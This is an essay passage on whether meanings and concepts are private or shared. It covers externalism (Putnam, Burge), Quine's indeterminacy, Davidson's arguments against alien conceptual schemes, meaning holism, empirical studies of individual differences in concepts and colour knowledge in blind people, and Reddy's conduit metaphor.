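Externalists also argue against the private meaning thesis, on the grounds that the meanings of even a speaker's ordinary words depend on things outside her mind. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam used Twin Earth to show that two assumptions philosophers had often held together cannot both be true. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and the second is that a word's meaning determines what it refers to. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could be in the same psychological state even though their word "water" refers to different liquids. Putnam gave up the first assumption.

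One objection is that human bodies are mostly water, so nobody on Twin Earth could be an exact double of anyone here. But Putnam had other examples. He said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on other English speakers who could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. It also gives a better account of Locke's child, who calls a peacock's tail gold. Jewellers and chemists can settle what "gold" refers to, so the child is mistaken about the tail.

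Burge extended externalism from words to thoughts. He asked readers to imagine the patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh living in a different community, with the same body, sensations and history. Doctors there use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. The man's sentence is now true, and Burge held that he no longer has a belief about arthritis at all. Nothing inside the man has changed, so his thoughts must depend partly on his community.

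One reply is that the man has the same idiosyncratic concept in both communities, and his first doctor corrects only his English. People do sometimes accept a correction to their wording alone, as when someone who says "Tuesday" but means Thursday changes the word and keeps her thought. But Burge's patient changes his mind about his thigh, which suggests he had been trying to think about the disease his doctor treats.

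If externalists are right, speakers may know less about their own meanings than they think. Suppose a woman is moved to Twin Earth in her sleep and stays there for years. Her word "water" would presumably come to refer to the local liquid without her noticing any change. Burge argued in 1988 that she would still know what she was thinking, because her thought "I am thinking that water is wet" includes the thought that water is wet and so has the same content. Even so, a chemist could tell which liquid she was thinking about and she couldn't tell by reflection, which is nearly the reverse of a meaning that only the speaker can know.

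### What stays in the head?

Internalists reply that something important is the same for Putnam's two men. When they are thirsty they both turn on the tap, and the same explanation seems to cover both. They call what the men share narrow content, and contrast it with wide content, which depends on surroundings as well. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested in the 1980s that narrow content is a function from surroundings to wide content. For the thought that each man expresses with "water", it would look like this:

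f(Earth) = water

f(Twin Earth) = the other liquid

The two men have the same function in their heads but live on different planets. Other internalists describe narrow content as the way a person would identify something in any surroundings, for instance as the clear, drinkable liquid in the local rivers.

Critics complain that we can't say what narrow content is without using words such as "river" and "liquid", whose own meanings may depend on our surroundings. This may be only a limit on how we describe narrow content. Critics also worry that narrow content varies with everything a person believes about water, so that hardly any two people on the same planet would share it. That problem is more serious for anyone who wants to use narrow content to explain what people have in common.

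Neither side of this dispute gives much support to the idea of private meaning. Narrow content is inside a person's head, but that doesn't make it unknowable to everyone else. Putnam's two men share the same narrow content, and a scientist who knew how a man would use "water" in many different surroundings could in principle work out the narrow content of his word.

The concepts most likely to have a private meaning are concepts of how an experience feels, like the one Mary might form when she leaves her black-and-white room. Suppose that before anyone tells her which colour she is looking at, she calls the new experience "R". A follower of Wittgenstein would ask what makes a later experience another R. But Mary can say that R is the experience she had when she looked at a ripe tomato, and anyone with normal sight can look at the tomato and form a concept in the same way. If it looks the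 same to them, they understand what she means by R.

Mary's word R would be strictly private only if nobody could ever find evidence, from the experience's causes, its effects or Mary's brain, about whether they had the same experience as her. Few sensations, if any, are that isolated. But if how the tomato looks to Mary is part of what she means by R, another person might understand the word perfectly without having proof that he does.

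## Could two minds have concepts that cannot be translated?

Concepts shared by a whole community aren't private, but an outsider might still be unable to translate them into his own language, or even to learn them. A complete failure of translation is hard to make sense of, because if we could interpret nothing that a creature did, we would have little reason to think it was talking. Partial failures are easier to find, and people can usually overcome them by learning a concept they had no word for. But some minds may be unable to learn some concepts at all.

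### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist working without an interpreter among people whose language is unrelated to any he knows. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". To test this guess, he has to ask "Gavagai?" when other things are in view, and he needs to know which answers mean yes and no. Suppose the answers he hears are "evet" and "yok". He can repeat the man's own remarks back to him, and whichever answer he usually gets probably means yes.

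In this way he can find out what Quine called the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai", which consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent and those that would prompt him to dissent. If these match the ones for the English one-word sentence "Rabbit", the linguist has a good translation of the sentence. But he still doesn't know whether the word applies to whole rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Pointing won't help, because nobody can point at a rabbit without also pointing at a part of it and at one of its stages.

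The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one they saw a minute ago, but first he has to decide how to translate the local expression that seems to mean "is the same as". If he keeps that translation, the answer "yes" suggests that gavagais are rabbits. If he translates the expression as "is a stage of the same animal as", the same answer suggests that they are rabbit stages. Quine thought that with enough adjustments elsewhere in the dictionary, either translation would fit everything the people say or are disposed to say.

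The British philosopher Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that the way speakers combine words can be evidence against some translations. If "gavagai" applied to parts of rabbits, people should agree that there is a white gavagai when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they don't, the linguist can save his translation by deciding that their word for "white" means "part of a white animal". Repairs like this may always be possible, but each one makes the dictionary stranger, and nothing the speakers do supports them.

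Quine concluded that when the linguist chooses between translations, there isn't "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". Where people's speech dispositions don't settle whether two expressions have the same meaning, he later wrote, the question has "no determinate answer, known or unknown" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Quine’s indeterminacies*, 2013). It is like asking the colour of Sherlock Holmes's toothbrush, which has no answer if Arthur Conan Doyle never gave it one. It differs from asking the colour of Conan Doyle's own toothbrush in 1890, which has an answer even if nobody ever discovers it.

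Quine therefore gives no support to the private meaning thesis. Locke thought there was a fact about how violets look to another man, even though nobody could find it out. Quine didn't think such a hidden fact lay behind "gavagai".

Quine's conclusion depends on the assumption that only dispositions to speak can settle what people mean. He considered whether a bilingual person's brain might settle it, and answered that another bilingual's brain could match the two languages differently even if both people spoke them the same way. That may be so, but if a man's brain tracks whole rabbits as they move and not rabbit stages, this seems to be some evidence about what he means. David Lewis suggested another constraint, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* lists as reference magnetism. On this view, some things are more natural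 than others and so are better candidates for what a word refers to. Even if both answers fail, the linguist has too many translations rather than none, so he isn't shut out of the speaker's mind.

### Davidson on alien languages

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, who had criticised drafts of Quine's book, used the linguist's problem to argue against the idea of radically alien minds. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he took a conceptual scheme to be a way of organising experience or the world, and asked whether two groups of people could have completely different ones. His argument runs roughly as follows.

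1. Two groups have completely different conceptual schemes only if neither can translate the other's language.
2. We have reason to regard an activity as speech only if we can credit the speakers with definite beliefs and intentions, and we can't do this in any detail without interpreting what they say.
3. To interpret people, we have to assume that they are right about most things in the world we share with them.
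4. So anyone we can recognise as a speaker mostly agrees with us and has a language that we can largely translate.
5. So we can't make sense of a wholly untranslatable language, or of a completely different conceptual scheme.

An example from sailing explains the third step. A ketch and a yawl both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. A ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for boats that you call ketches. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. You can choose between them because you take most of his other beliefs for granted. A linguist among strangers doesn't know what they believe or what their words mean, so he has to begin by assuming that most of the sentences they accept are true. Philosophers call this the principle of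 charity. The principle allows that speakers are sometimes wrong, but Davidson thought we couldn't identify their mistakes without it.

There is a gap between the fourth step and the fifth, because an untranslatable language might exist even if we could never recognise it. Davidson knew that defining a language as something we can translate would settle nothing, so he considered whether a conceptual scheme might be something that fits all possible evidence. But he took fitting all the evidence to be the same as being true, so a completely different scheme would have to be largely true and yet untranslatable.

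He argued that we can't make sense of this combination, and appealed to the Polish logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth. For every sentence s of a language, the theory must imply a statement of this form:

s is true if and only if p

Here p is a translation of s into the language we are using. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concluded that we don't understand truth, as applied to language, independently of translation.

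Tarski's test shows what we need in order to state the conditions under which each sentence is true, but it doesn't show that we have to translate a sentence before we can believe it is true. A traveller who can't read a Hungarian timetable may notice that people consult it, walk to a platform and catch their trains. She then has good reason to think the timetable is mostly correct, even if no one could translate it for her.

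Davidson discussed a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian and a Saturnian tells us that he can translate Plutonian, which we can't. Davidson replied that we would begin to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian. Perhaps we would at first, but if we had talked successfully with Saturnians for years about everything else, it would be more reasonable to take his word for it. The argument gives us good reason to doubt claims about a language we can't interpret at all, but it doesn't prove that no such language could exist.

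### Two speakers and a table

Davidson argued in "The Second Person", a talk he gave in Paris in 1989, that thinking itself depends on other people. A child learns to say "table" when she sees one. The table causes her to speak, but so do the light reaching her eyes and the activity in her optic nerve, so it isn't obvious which she is responding to. A man watching her also sees tables as alike, and he notices that she makes a similar sound whenever she sees one. The table is the common cause of his responses and hers, so it is what her word is about. Davidson called this triangulation, with the child, the man and the table at the three corners.

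Davidson held that a creature that had never interacted with another in this way would have no definite thoughts about the world, and no idea that it could be mistaken. Nagel (1999), in *Davidson's New Cogito*, relates this view to the "egocentric predicament", in which a mind has to work out what lies beyond its own ideas using only those ideas. He reads Davidson as trying to show that we can't get into this predicament, rather than offering a way out of it.

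The argument probably shows less than that. The man's and the child's responses also meet at the table's surface and at its present stage, so the argument doesn't rule out Quine's alternatives. One creature may also be able to do some of the triangulating alone. A dog that smells a bone, digs and finds nothing has two senses aimed at the same thing, and it will try somewhere else. Davidson would answer that the dog has changed its behaviour without having the concept of a mistake. That may be right, but he would still need to show that only another speaker could supply it. Triangulation is more convincing as an account of how people come to talk about the same things.

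### Concepts we could never learn

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel attacked Davidson's earlier argument. He asked readers to imagine people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never grasp some of our concepts. In the same way, there might be beings so far beyond us that we could never grasp some of theirs, and some aspects of reality might be conceivable only with those concepts.

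The word "permanent" matters. In AskPhilosophers' *Do you think that there are things humans cannot understand*, a reader objects to a version of the example in which nine-year-olds can't understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, because nine-year-olds are very clever and may only lack time and information. The objection is fair to real children, but it doesn't apply to people who would never get any further however long they studied.

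Such people would easily recognise that we speak a language. They could talk to us about the weather, dinner and lost shoes, and would find us mostly right. Then they might hear an electrician use the word "voltage", fail to understand her explanation, and watch her repair a radio that none of them could. They would have good evidence that she had a concept they lacked, even though they couldn't translate her word.

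Davidson's case against complete failure of translation doesn't rule this out, because most translation succeeds here. He allowed that we can be clear about breakdowns in translation "when they are local enough". His further argument about partial failures was that when people seem to think differently from us, no general principle settles whether they have different concepts or just different beliefs. That choice may well be arbitrary when two adults argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, but it seems less arbitrary when one side can't learn to use the other's word at all.

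Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, defends Davidson with a different kind of case. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The adults show her on the board that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, but she can't follow. She has every concept she needs, including king, move and checkmate. Edward imagines that some limit in her mind will always keep her from understanding explanations this complex. So there can be truths that our language can express but we can't understand, and Davidson can accept that reality goes beyond what we can conceive.

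This is a good defence against the charge that Davidson limits reality to what human beings can understand. But it doesn't deal with missing concepts, since Edward's child isn't missing any. Nagel's people might borrow the word "voltage" and rely on electricians to settle what it refers to, as Putnam relied on other people for "elm". They could then talk about voltage while understanding almost nothing about it. A community made up only of such people would have no electricians to rely on. We may be in the same position with some concepts, although the computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought that even aliens would arrive at some of ours.

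### Translating and learning

Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher of science, claimed that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length goes into both a whole number of times. In a passage from 1970 that Davidson quotes, Kuhn wrote that words such as "mass" and "element" survive a scientific revolution, but some of them no longer attach to nature in the same way. Davidson took "incommensurable" to mean "not intertranslatable", and remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at describing what things were like before a revolution, using language from after it.

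Kuhn answered in 1983 that he had meant only that a small group of connected terms resists translation when a theory changes, while most words keep their meanings. He called this local incommensurability. His main example was phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. Philip Kitcher had argued that we can often say in modern terms what these chemists were talking about. When Joseph Priestley wrote about "dephlogisticated air", he was often referring to oxygen. Kuhn agreed, but thought that replacing Priestley's terms with modern ones would leave gaps in the text. "Dephlogisticated air" describes a gas that has lost its phlogiston, and the word "oxygen" doesn't convey this. A reader who saw only the modern words wouldn't know why Priestley thought that things burned so well in the gas.

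Historians can nevertheless explain what "phlogiston" meant. Kuhn replied to Davidson that this is teaching rather than translation. A historian learns the old chemists' terms from how the chemists used them, then teaches those terms to her readers. Children learn their first language without translating it. Kuhn thought Quine's linguist might even learn to recognise gavagais by features for which English has no words. The linguist would then know what "gavagai" meant without being able to translate it.

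Quine had described a similar gap between English and a jungle language. "Neutrinos lack mass", which physicists then believed, can't be translated into the jungle language unless someone invents new words or stretches old ones. He denied that the sentence has a meaning independent of every language, which English captures and the jungle language doesn't. But the jungle people could study physics, and then they would have the words they needed. Chess players have similarly learned new ideas from a computer program's games.

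A defender of Davidson may say that English can translate the foreign sentence once it has borrowed a word. But then "translatable into our language" means little more than "learnable by us", and Nagel doubted that we could learn every concept.

### Wittgenstein's lion

Wittgenstein wrote in the second part of *Philosophical Investigations*, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." The remark is hard to believe if it is a claim about language, as readers often take it to be. On that reading, words make sense only as part of a way of living, and a lion's life is too unlike ours for us to make sense of his words. But lions eat, sleep, fight and look after their young, so we should be able to understand a lion who said he was hungry. And if we could interpret nothing he said, we would face Davidson's question of why we should think he was talking.

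Dennett drew the opposite conclusion in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He thought we would understand a talking lion perfectly well, but would learn little from him about other lions, because having a language would make his mind too unusual.

The sentences leading up to the remark suggest a third reading. Wittgenstein had just described someone who arrives in a country with entirely strange traditions. Even if he masters the language, he may not understand the people, and knowing what they say to themselves wouldn't solve the problem. Constantine Sandis takes Wittgenstein to mean that we wouldn't understand the lion himself, whether or not we understood his sentences. A lion might tell us in clear English that he had killed a rival's cubs that morning, and we might have no idea what to make of him. This reading fits the context best, and it means the remark isn't about untranslatable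 concepts.

### Does any difference make a different concept?

The disputes so far have mostly been about unusual gaps between minds that have much in common. Meaning holism is the view that a concept's content depends on all its links to the thinker's other concepts and beliefs. It seems to imply that no two minds share any concepts.

1. A concept's content depends on all its links to the thinker's other concepts and beliefs.
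2. No two people have exactly the same concepts and beliefs.
3. So no concept has exactly the same links in two people's minds.
4. So no two people share any concept.

Suppose two sisters agree on 990 of the 1,000 things that either believes about dogs. By this argument, they have different concepts of a dog. It also implies that if one sister learns today that greyhounds sleep most of the day, she no longer has the concept of a dog that she had yesterday.

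In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore treated such consequences as a reason to reject holism. If the sisters have different concepts, one can't contradict the other about whether their dog needs a walk, just as Frege's two people can't contradict each other about their banknotes. This would also be a problem for psychology, because even a generalisation as simple as "thirsty people who believe there is water in a glass usually drink it" requires many people to have the same belief.

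But it isn't easy to reject the first premise only in part. Some links do seem essential to a concept, such as the link between "dog" and "animal". If Quine was right that no principled line separates defining claims from other widely shared beliefs, it is hard to say which links are essential. Fodor thought that none are, and that a concept is the concept of a dog because it is causally connected to dogs.

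The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland replied that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones, to understand one another, and that the sisters' concepts are very similar. Fodor and Lepore asked how he would measure the similarity. Counting shared beliefs wouldn't work, because the sisters share the belief that dogs bark only if they share the concept of barking. Churchland preferred to treat a concept as a position in a space whose dimensions come from the activity of nerve cells. But two positions seem comparable only if they are in the same space, and different brains don't have the same cells.

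In 1998, Churchland answered that we can compare the distances within each space. Suppose these are the distances between three of the sisters' concepts:

| Concepts | First sister | Second sister |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | 4 |
| Dog and cat | 5 | 10 |
| Wolf and cat | 6 | 12 |

The second sister's distances are all twice the first's, so the two sets of concepts have the same shape. We can see this without knowing the dimensions of either space, just as researchers can compare two groups' colour experiences without matching the colours in advance. This answers the objection about how to measure similarity.

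But matching distances can't show what the concepts are about. Adam and his double on Twin Earth could have the same structure of concepts and still refer to different liquids. Churchland's account therefore needs something like Davidson's triangulation or Fodor's causal connection, either of which could link both sisters' concepts to the dog in their kitchen.

Given that link, the holist's argument seems to hold for conceptions but not for concepts. Two people's conceptions of something probably never match exactly, and how closely they need to match depends on what the people want to do. Burge's patient can make an appointment knowing very little about arthritis, but his doctor and a surgeon would need to agree about much more before the surgeon operated on his wrist.

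## How much do people's concepts differ?

Real people seem to disagree about ordinary things far more than the two sisters did about dogs. When researchers ask strangers which animals are alike, or what a plant is, the answers vary widely, and most people don't realise how unusual their own answers are. But these answers reveal people's conceptions, and two people with different conceptions may still be thinking about the same thing. People born blind, for example, reason about colour much as sighted people do without ever having seen it.

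### Chickens, whales and penguins

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half judged ten common animals and the other half judged ten politicians. Each participant was given one target and all 36 pairs of the other nine items, and chose which item in each pair was more like the target (for example, whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale). Every question came up twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

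People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't choosing at random. To estimate how many different conceptions people held, the researchers used a statistical model that sorts people into clusters. The model is weighted toward a few large clusters. Before any answers are taken into account, an eleventh person has a 6 in 11 chance of joining a cluster that already has six members, and a 1 in 11 chance of starting a new one. But the model also assumes that two members of a cluster agree about as often as one person agrees with herself. If their answers differ much more than that, a split becomes more likely.

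With about 100 people per target, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The sample had probably missed some conceptions, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't caught yet. If n people fall into S clusters, of which f<sub>1</sub> have one member and f<sub>2</sub> have two, its basic form is:

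estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f<sub>1</sub>² / (2f<sub>2</sub>)

If 100 people fall into ten clusters, four with one member and two with two, the formula gives 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. The study's version also uses the numbers of clusters with three and four members. Its estimates reached about 50 for some words, and Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

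These totals depend on the questions, since a longer list would probably have split some clusters further. The chance that two randomly chosen people belong to the same cluster is less sensitive to the questions, because it depends mainly on the largest clusters. It ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

Participants were poor judges of how many people agreed with them. When the true number was below about 80%, they tended to guess two-thirds, whatever it was. This was a reasonable guess for fairly popular answers, but people whose answer almost nobody shared also believed they were in the majority.

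In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features of the same animals or politicians, and their answers formed a similar number of clusters. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most also agreed that Donald Trump is rich, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting.

Marti and colleagues describe the clusters as different concepts, but "conceptions" seems a better word. Two people who disagree about whether Trump is interesting are still talking about the same man. They may also differ over what counts as interesting, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who says that a penguin is more like a chicken than a whale may be thinking of feathers, while someone who chooses the whale may be thinking of swimming, but both would point to the same birds at a zoo. Each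 could also have settled on one way of comparing animals at the start and kept to it. Their answers would then be consistent even if they had the same concept of a penguin.

*Avoiding Conflict* (2021) points out that even people who give the same answers in such tasks don't necessarily have identical concepts. For example, two people may both choose the chicken, one because it has feathers and the other because it lays eggs.

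### Nine definitions

Asking people for definitions lets them decide for themselves which features matter. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to complete sentences such as "A plant is…" in their own words, using 100 to 150 characters. A sentence encoder, a language model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, then turned each definition into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers calculated the dissimilarity between person i's definition and person j's from the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

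δ<sub>ij</sub> = (1 − cos(v<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>)) / 2

They called one minus the average dissimilarity the sharedness of a concept. They also wanted to know whether some people's definitions were unlike everyone else's, so they divided each dissimilarity into parts:

δ<sub>ij</sub> = α + a<sub>i</sub> + a<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here α is the average, a<sub>i</sub> is how much further than average person i's definition tends to be from other people's, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is whatever is specific to the pair i and j. If the a's have variance τ² and the ε's have variance σ², the idiosyncrasy of the concept is 2τ²/(2τ² + σ²). When the variances are equal, idiosyncrasy is two-thirds.

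| Domain | Concept | Sharedness | Idiosyncrasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Plant | 0.787 | 0.687 |
| Natural | Flower | 0.814 | 0.701 |
| Natural | Rose | 0.846 | 0.695 |
| Artefact | Clothing | 0.809 | 0.666 |
| Artefact | Jacket | 0.847 | 0.725 |
| Artefact | Blazer | 0.833 | 0.690 |
| Social | Game | 0.789 | 0.646 |
| Social | Board game | 0.815 | 0.697 |
| Social | Chess | 0.822 | 0.689 |

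A sharedness of 0.8 is less close agreement than it sounds, because even definitions of a rose and definitions of a jacket score about 0.67 on the same scale. Two people's definitions of a plant were, on average, slightly less alike than definitions of a rose and of a flower, which score about 0.80. Small differences in sharedness between concepts may not mean much, however, because the encoder may represent some subjects in finer detail than others.

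In each domain, people agreed least about the most general concept. Similarly, the earlier *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (Wang and Bi, 2021) compared the meanings of 90 words across 20 adults and found that people differed more on more abstract words. Durstewitz and Buehler found no greater agreement about natural things, though they had reason to expect it, since everyone can look at the same flowers. They treat these patterns as illustrations because they studied only three concepts in each domain.

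They take the high idiosyncrasy scores to support the idea that individuals have stable personal representations of concepts. But each participant defined each concept only once. A man who had played poker the night before might define a game as a way to gamble, which would be far from everyone else's definition, but write something quite ordinary a week later. To show that the differences are stable, the researchers would need to ask the same people again.

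They also tested whether the definitions predicted people's choices. For each concept, participants made two choices, each between a pair of descriptions, picking the one that better matched their own understanding. For "plant", one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their definition in the encoder's space. These predictions were right 63.0% of the time, against 50% by chance. When participants faced some of the same choices again, they gave the same answer 89.3% of the time, which the researchers treat as a ceiling on prediction accuracy.

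But another participant's definition predicted a person's choices almost as well, at 60.6%. Always guessing the more popular description in each pair would have been right about 72% of the time, according to the counts Durstewitz and Buehler report. The comparison isn't fair, because the encoder had no access to the popular answers, but it still suggests that the definitions captured little of how one person's idea of a plant differs from another's.

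A short definition can show which features come to mind when someone explains a word, but not everything she would recognise or what her word refers to. People leave out what seems too obvious to mention, so someone defining a rose may not mention its roots. They may also repeat something like a dictionary entry instead of describing their own understanding. About 81% of the participants weren't native English speakers, and although all had to be proficient, some differences may have come from vocabulary. Most people can also recognise far more than they can define. Putnam might have given the same definition for "elm" and "beech", and Wittgenstein used "game" as an example of a word that people use well without being able to say what all games have in common.

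### The same story in different brains

Brain scans don't depend on what people can put into words. In *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant (2025) used functional MRI to scan 24 people while they listened to the same stories. For each small block of brain tissue, or voxel, the researchers fitted a model that predicts its activity from the words in the story. The model's weights describe which kinds of meaning the voxel responds to. The researchers then measured how far one person's weights would have to move to match those of the rest of the group. They did this with optimal transport, the family of methods Kawakita's team used to match colours.

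The study found systematic differences between listeners, which were largest in regions that represent social information. Gallant Lab (2025), in a notice announcing the preprint, said the differences reflect cognitive traits unique to each person, but the abstract says only that they may.

Durstewitz and Buehler cite this work's finding that person-specific signatures explained over 30% of the variance within a participant but less than 2% in others. A signature describes how one person differs from the group, so it isn't surprising that it fits other people badly. The 2% figure therefore doesn't measure how much meaning people share.

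The study also doesn't show that the listeners understood the stories differently. A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2025) praised the method but expected many readers to ask how the differences relate to behaviour. The reviewer also wanted to know whether the same person's weights would be similar for two halves of the stories. The researchers had scaled each voxel's weights by how well the model predicted its activity, and the reviewer worried that someone might look different only because their data were less predictable.

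Some evidence suggests that individual differences of this kind matter to behaviour. *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity* (Charest, Kievit and colleagues, 2014) linked the way a person's brain represents particular objects to that person's own judgments of how similar the objects are.

But brains can also represent things in the same way while using different locations to do it. Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2026), in *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, compared brains both by where activity occurs and by the pattern of similarities among each brain's responses. They report that further up the hierarchy of brain areas, the locations differ more between brains while the patterns of similarity differ less. Visconti di Oleggio Castello's method seems to compare what voxels respond to rather than where they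 are, so this finding doesn't refute the earlier result. But it is a good reason not to treat every difference between two brains as a difference in meaning.

### Colour without sight

Someone born blind differs from sighted people in a more basic way, at least where colour is concerned. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the National Eye Institute (2021) about a common intuition, dating back to Locke, that a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. Locke thought such a person might even take "yellow" to mean the marigold's texture.

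Bedny's group found something close to the opposite in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021). They asked blind and sighted adults for the usual colours of things such as strawberries and stop signs. Blind adults agreed less often about these colours than sighted adults did, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, but they were less confident about two cars. Bananas naturally have a typical colour, and a stop sign's colour helps drivers notice it, whereas a car works equally well in any colour.

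Both groups applied this reasoning to objects the researchers had invented. Participants couldn't have remembered the colours of these objects, so they had to work from what kind of thing each one was and whether its colour mattered to its use. Blind and sighted people again made similar predictions. Kim and colleagues argue that people develop an intuitive theory of colour whether or not they can see, and that this theory may be easier to learn than the colours of particular things.

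Barratt writes in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language. That could also explain why the simpler facts are harder to learn. Sighted people have little reason to tell each other that strawberries are red, but they talk about fruit changing colour as it ripens and what colour to paint a car.

Language seems to convey even odd associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

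Blind people can know facts about colour without using them as sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an earlier study in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. It also mentions a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

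A blind woman may have to ask a friend whether a red shirt matches her trousers, but she can still think about red, as Putnam could think about elms. If she believes that strawberries are blue, her friend can correct her, as the doctor corrected Burge's patient.

She can work out something new, such as whether two unfamiliar objects are likely to be the same colour, and explain why. This is evidence against the answer a follower of Locke might give, that she has learned what people say about red without having the concept. She does lack the concept of how red looks, which Mary gained on leaving her room.

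## How can minds communicate without sharing thoughts?

A woman born blind can help a sighted friend choose a red scarf, even though the word "red" brings something to her friend's mind that it can't bring to hers. This makes more sense if communicating means giving clues rather than moving a thought from one head to another. The hearer would build his own thought from the clues, and he and the speaker could find out whether it was close enough for what they wanted to do.

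The American linguist Michael Reddy thought that English hides this work from its speakers. In *The conduit metaphor* (1979), he collected phrases people use to talk about communication, such as putting feelings into words, packing ideas into a paragraph, getting a point across and getting something out of a text. He estimated that about 70% of such expressions treat words as containers that a speaker fills and a hearer empties. Grady, in *The “Conduit Metaphor” Revisited*, describes the metaphor as a hypothesised association in people's minds. A list of phrases isn't enough to support that hypothesis, since people who talk about the sunrise don't usually believe that the sun goes round the earth.

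But the metaphor of words as containers for thoughts can cause confusion. In "I got your message, but I haven't read it", "message" means marks on a screen, while in "I get the message, I'll leave him alone", it means what somebody has understood. If words contained thoughts, the difference would hardly matter. In the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948, the sender and receiver have the same list of possible messages and the same code, and the receiver uses the signal to select a message from the list. The signal doesn't contain the message in the way the metaphor suggests. Three binary digits are enough to identify one of eight equally likely messages, but they are useless to someone who doesn't have the list.

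### The toolmakers

To show what communication would be like without a shared list, Reddy imagined a round compound divided like a wheel, with one person in each sector. The sectors have different plants, rocks and water. Nobody can visit or see into another sector, but machinery at the hub carries sheets of paper between sectors, so people can exchange drawings of things they have made. They know only what they can infer about each other from the drawings.

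Alex, who lives among trees, builds a wooden rake and sends drawings of it to Bob, Curt and Don. Bob's sector is full of rocks. He finds wood for the handle but makes the head out of stone, because Alex's drawing doesn't show the material. When he fits the two together, he realises that the tool will be heavy and decides that it must be for digging up rocks. He supposes that Alex is either very strong or has only small rocks. Bob reduces the head to two prongs to save weight, which turns the tool into a pickaxe, and sends everyone drawings of it. Alex builds a wooden version, sees little use for it and suspects that Bob has misunderstood him, so he sends a second drawing of the rake's head. Meanwhile, Curt has made a hoe for cutting roots in his swamp, and Don has made a gaff for fishing.

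Alex left out the material because it hadn't occurred to him that anyone might use something other than wood. A returned drawing can reveal an assumption like this, which he could never have found by checking his own drawing more carefully. After many exchanges, the neighbours can work out what materials the others have and what their tools are for. If the conduit metaphor were accurate, they wouldn't need these exchanges, because Alex could put his rake in a machine at the hub and exact copies would appear in every sector.

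Humanist's *20.092 problematic metaphors* quotes Reddy's conclusion that "there is no culture in books or libraries". He meant that a library holds only marks, and that a reader without enough skill and experience can't rebuild a cultural heritage from them. This is true of someone who opens Virgil without knowing any Latin. But the marks still limit how a competent reader can interpret them, so someone who can read a recipe for bread won't take it for a recipe for soup.

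Alex and Bob are also more isolated in the compound than people are in ordinary life. If they could meet, Alex could show Bob a piece of wood. Most people learn their first words for things they can see and touch with someone else, as the child in Davidson's example learns "table".

### Instructions for the imagination

Dor (2023), in *Communication for collaborative computation*, argues that pointing, demonstration and pantomime work well when everyone can experience what the communication is about. He argues that language goes further because it lets people work together on things they haven't experienced together, with the speaker giving the hearer instructions for imagining them.

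Suppose a woman tells her brother about a hotel with a steep, narrow staircase that smelled of bleach. He has never been there, so he imagines it by drawing on staircases he has climbed and bleach he has smelled. When she adds that the stairs turned sharply halfway up, he changes the picture. He may imagine them turning left, though the real ones turn right. That doesn't matter if she is only explaining why she was tired, but it might if he has to get a wardrobe up the stairs.

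Dor describes the hearer as letting the speaker partly manage some of his thinking. That fits the brother's willingness to change the staircase, although a hearer can always stop cooperating, or imagine the scene without believing any of it. Dor also claims that only humans communicate by instructing one another in this way. This is harder to establish, but the account of the staircase doesn't depend on it.

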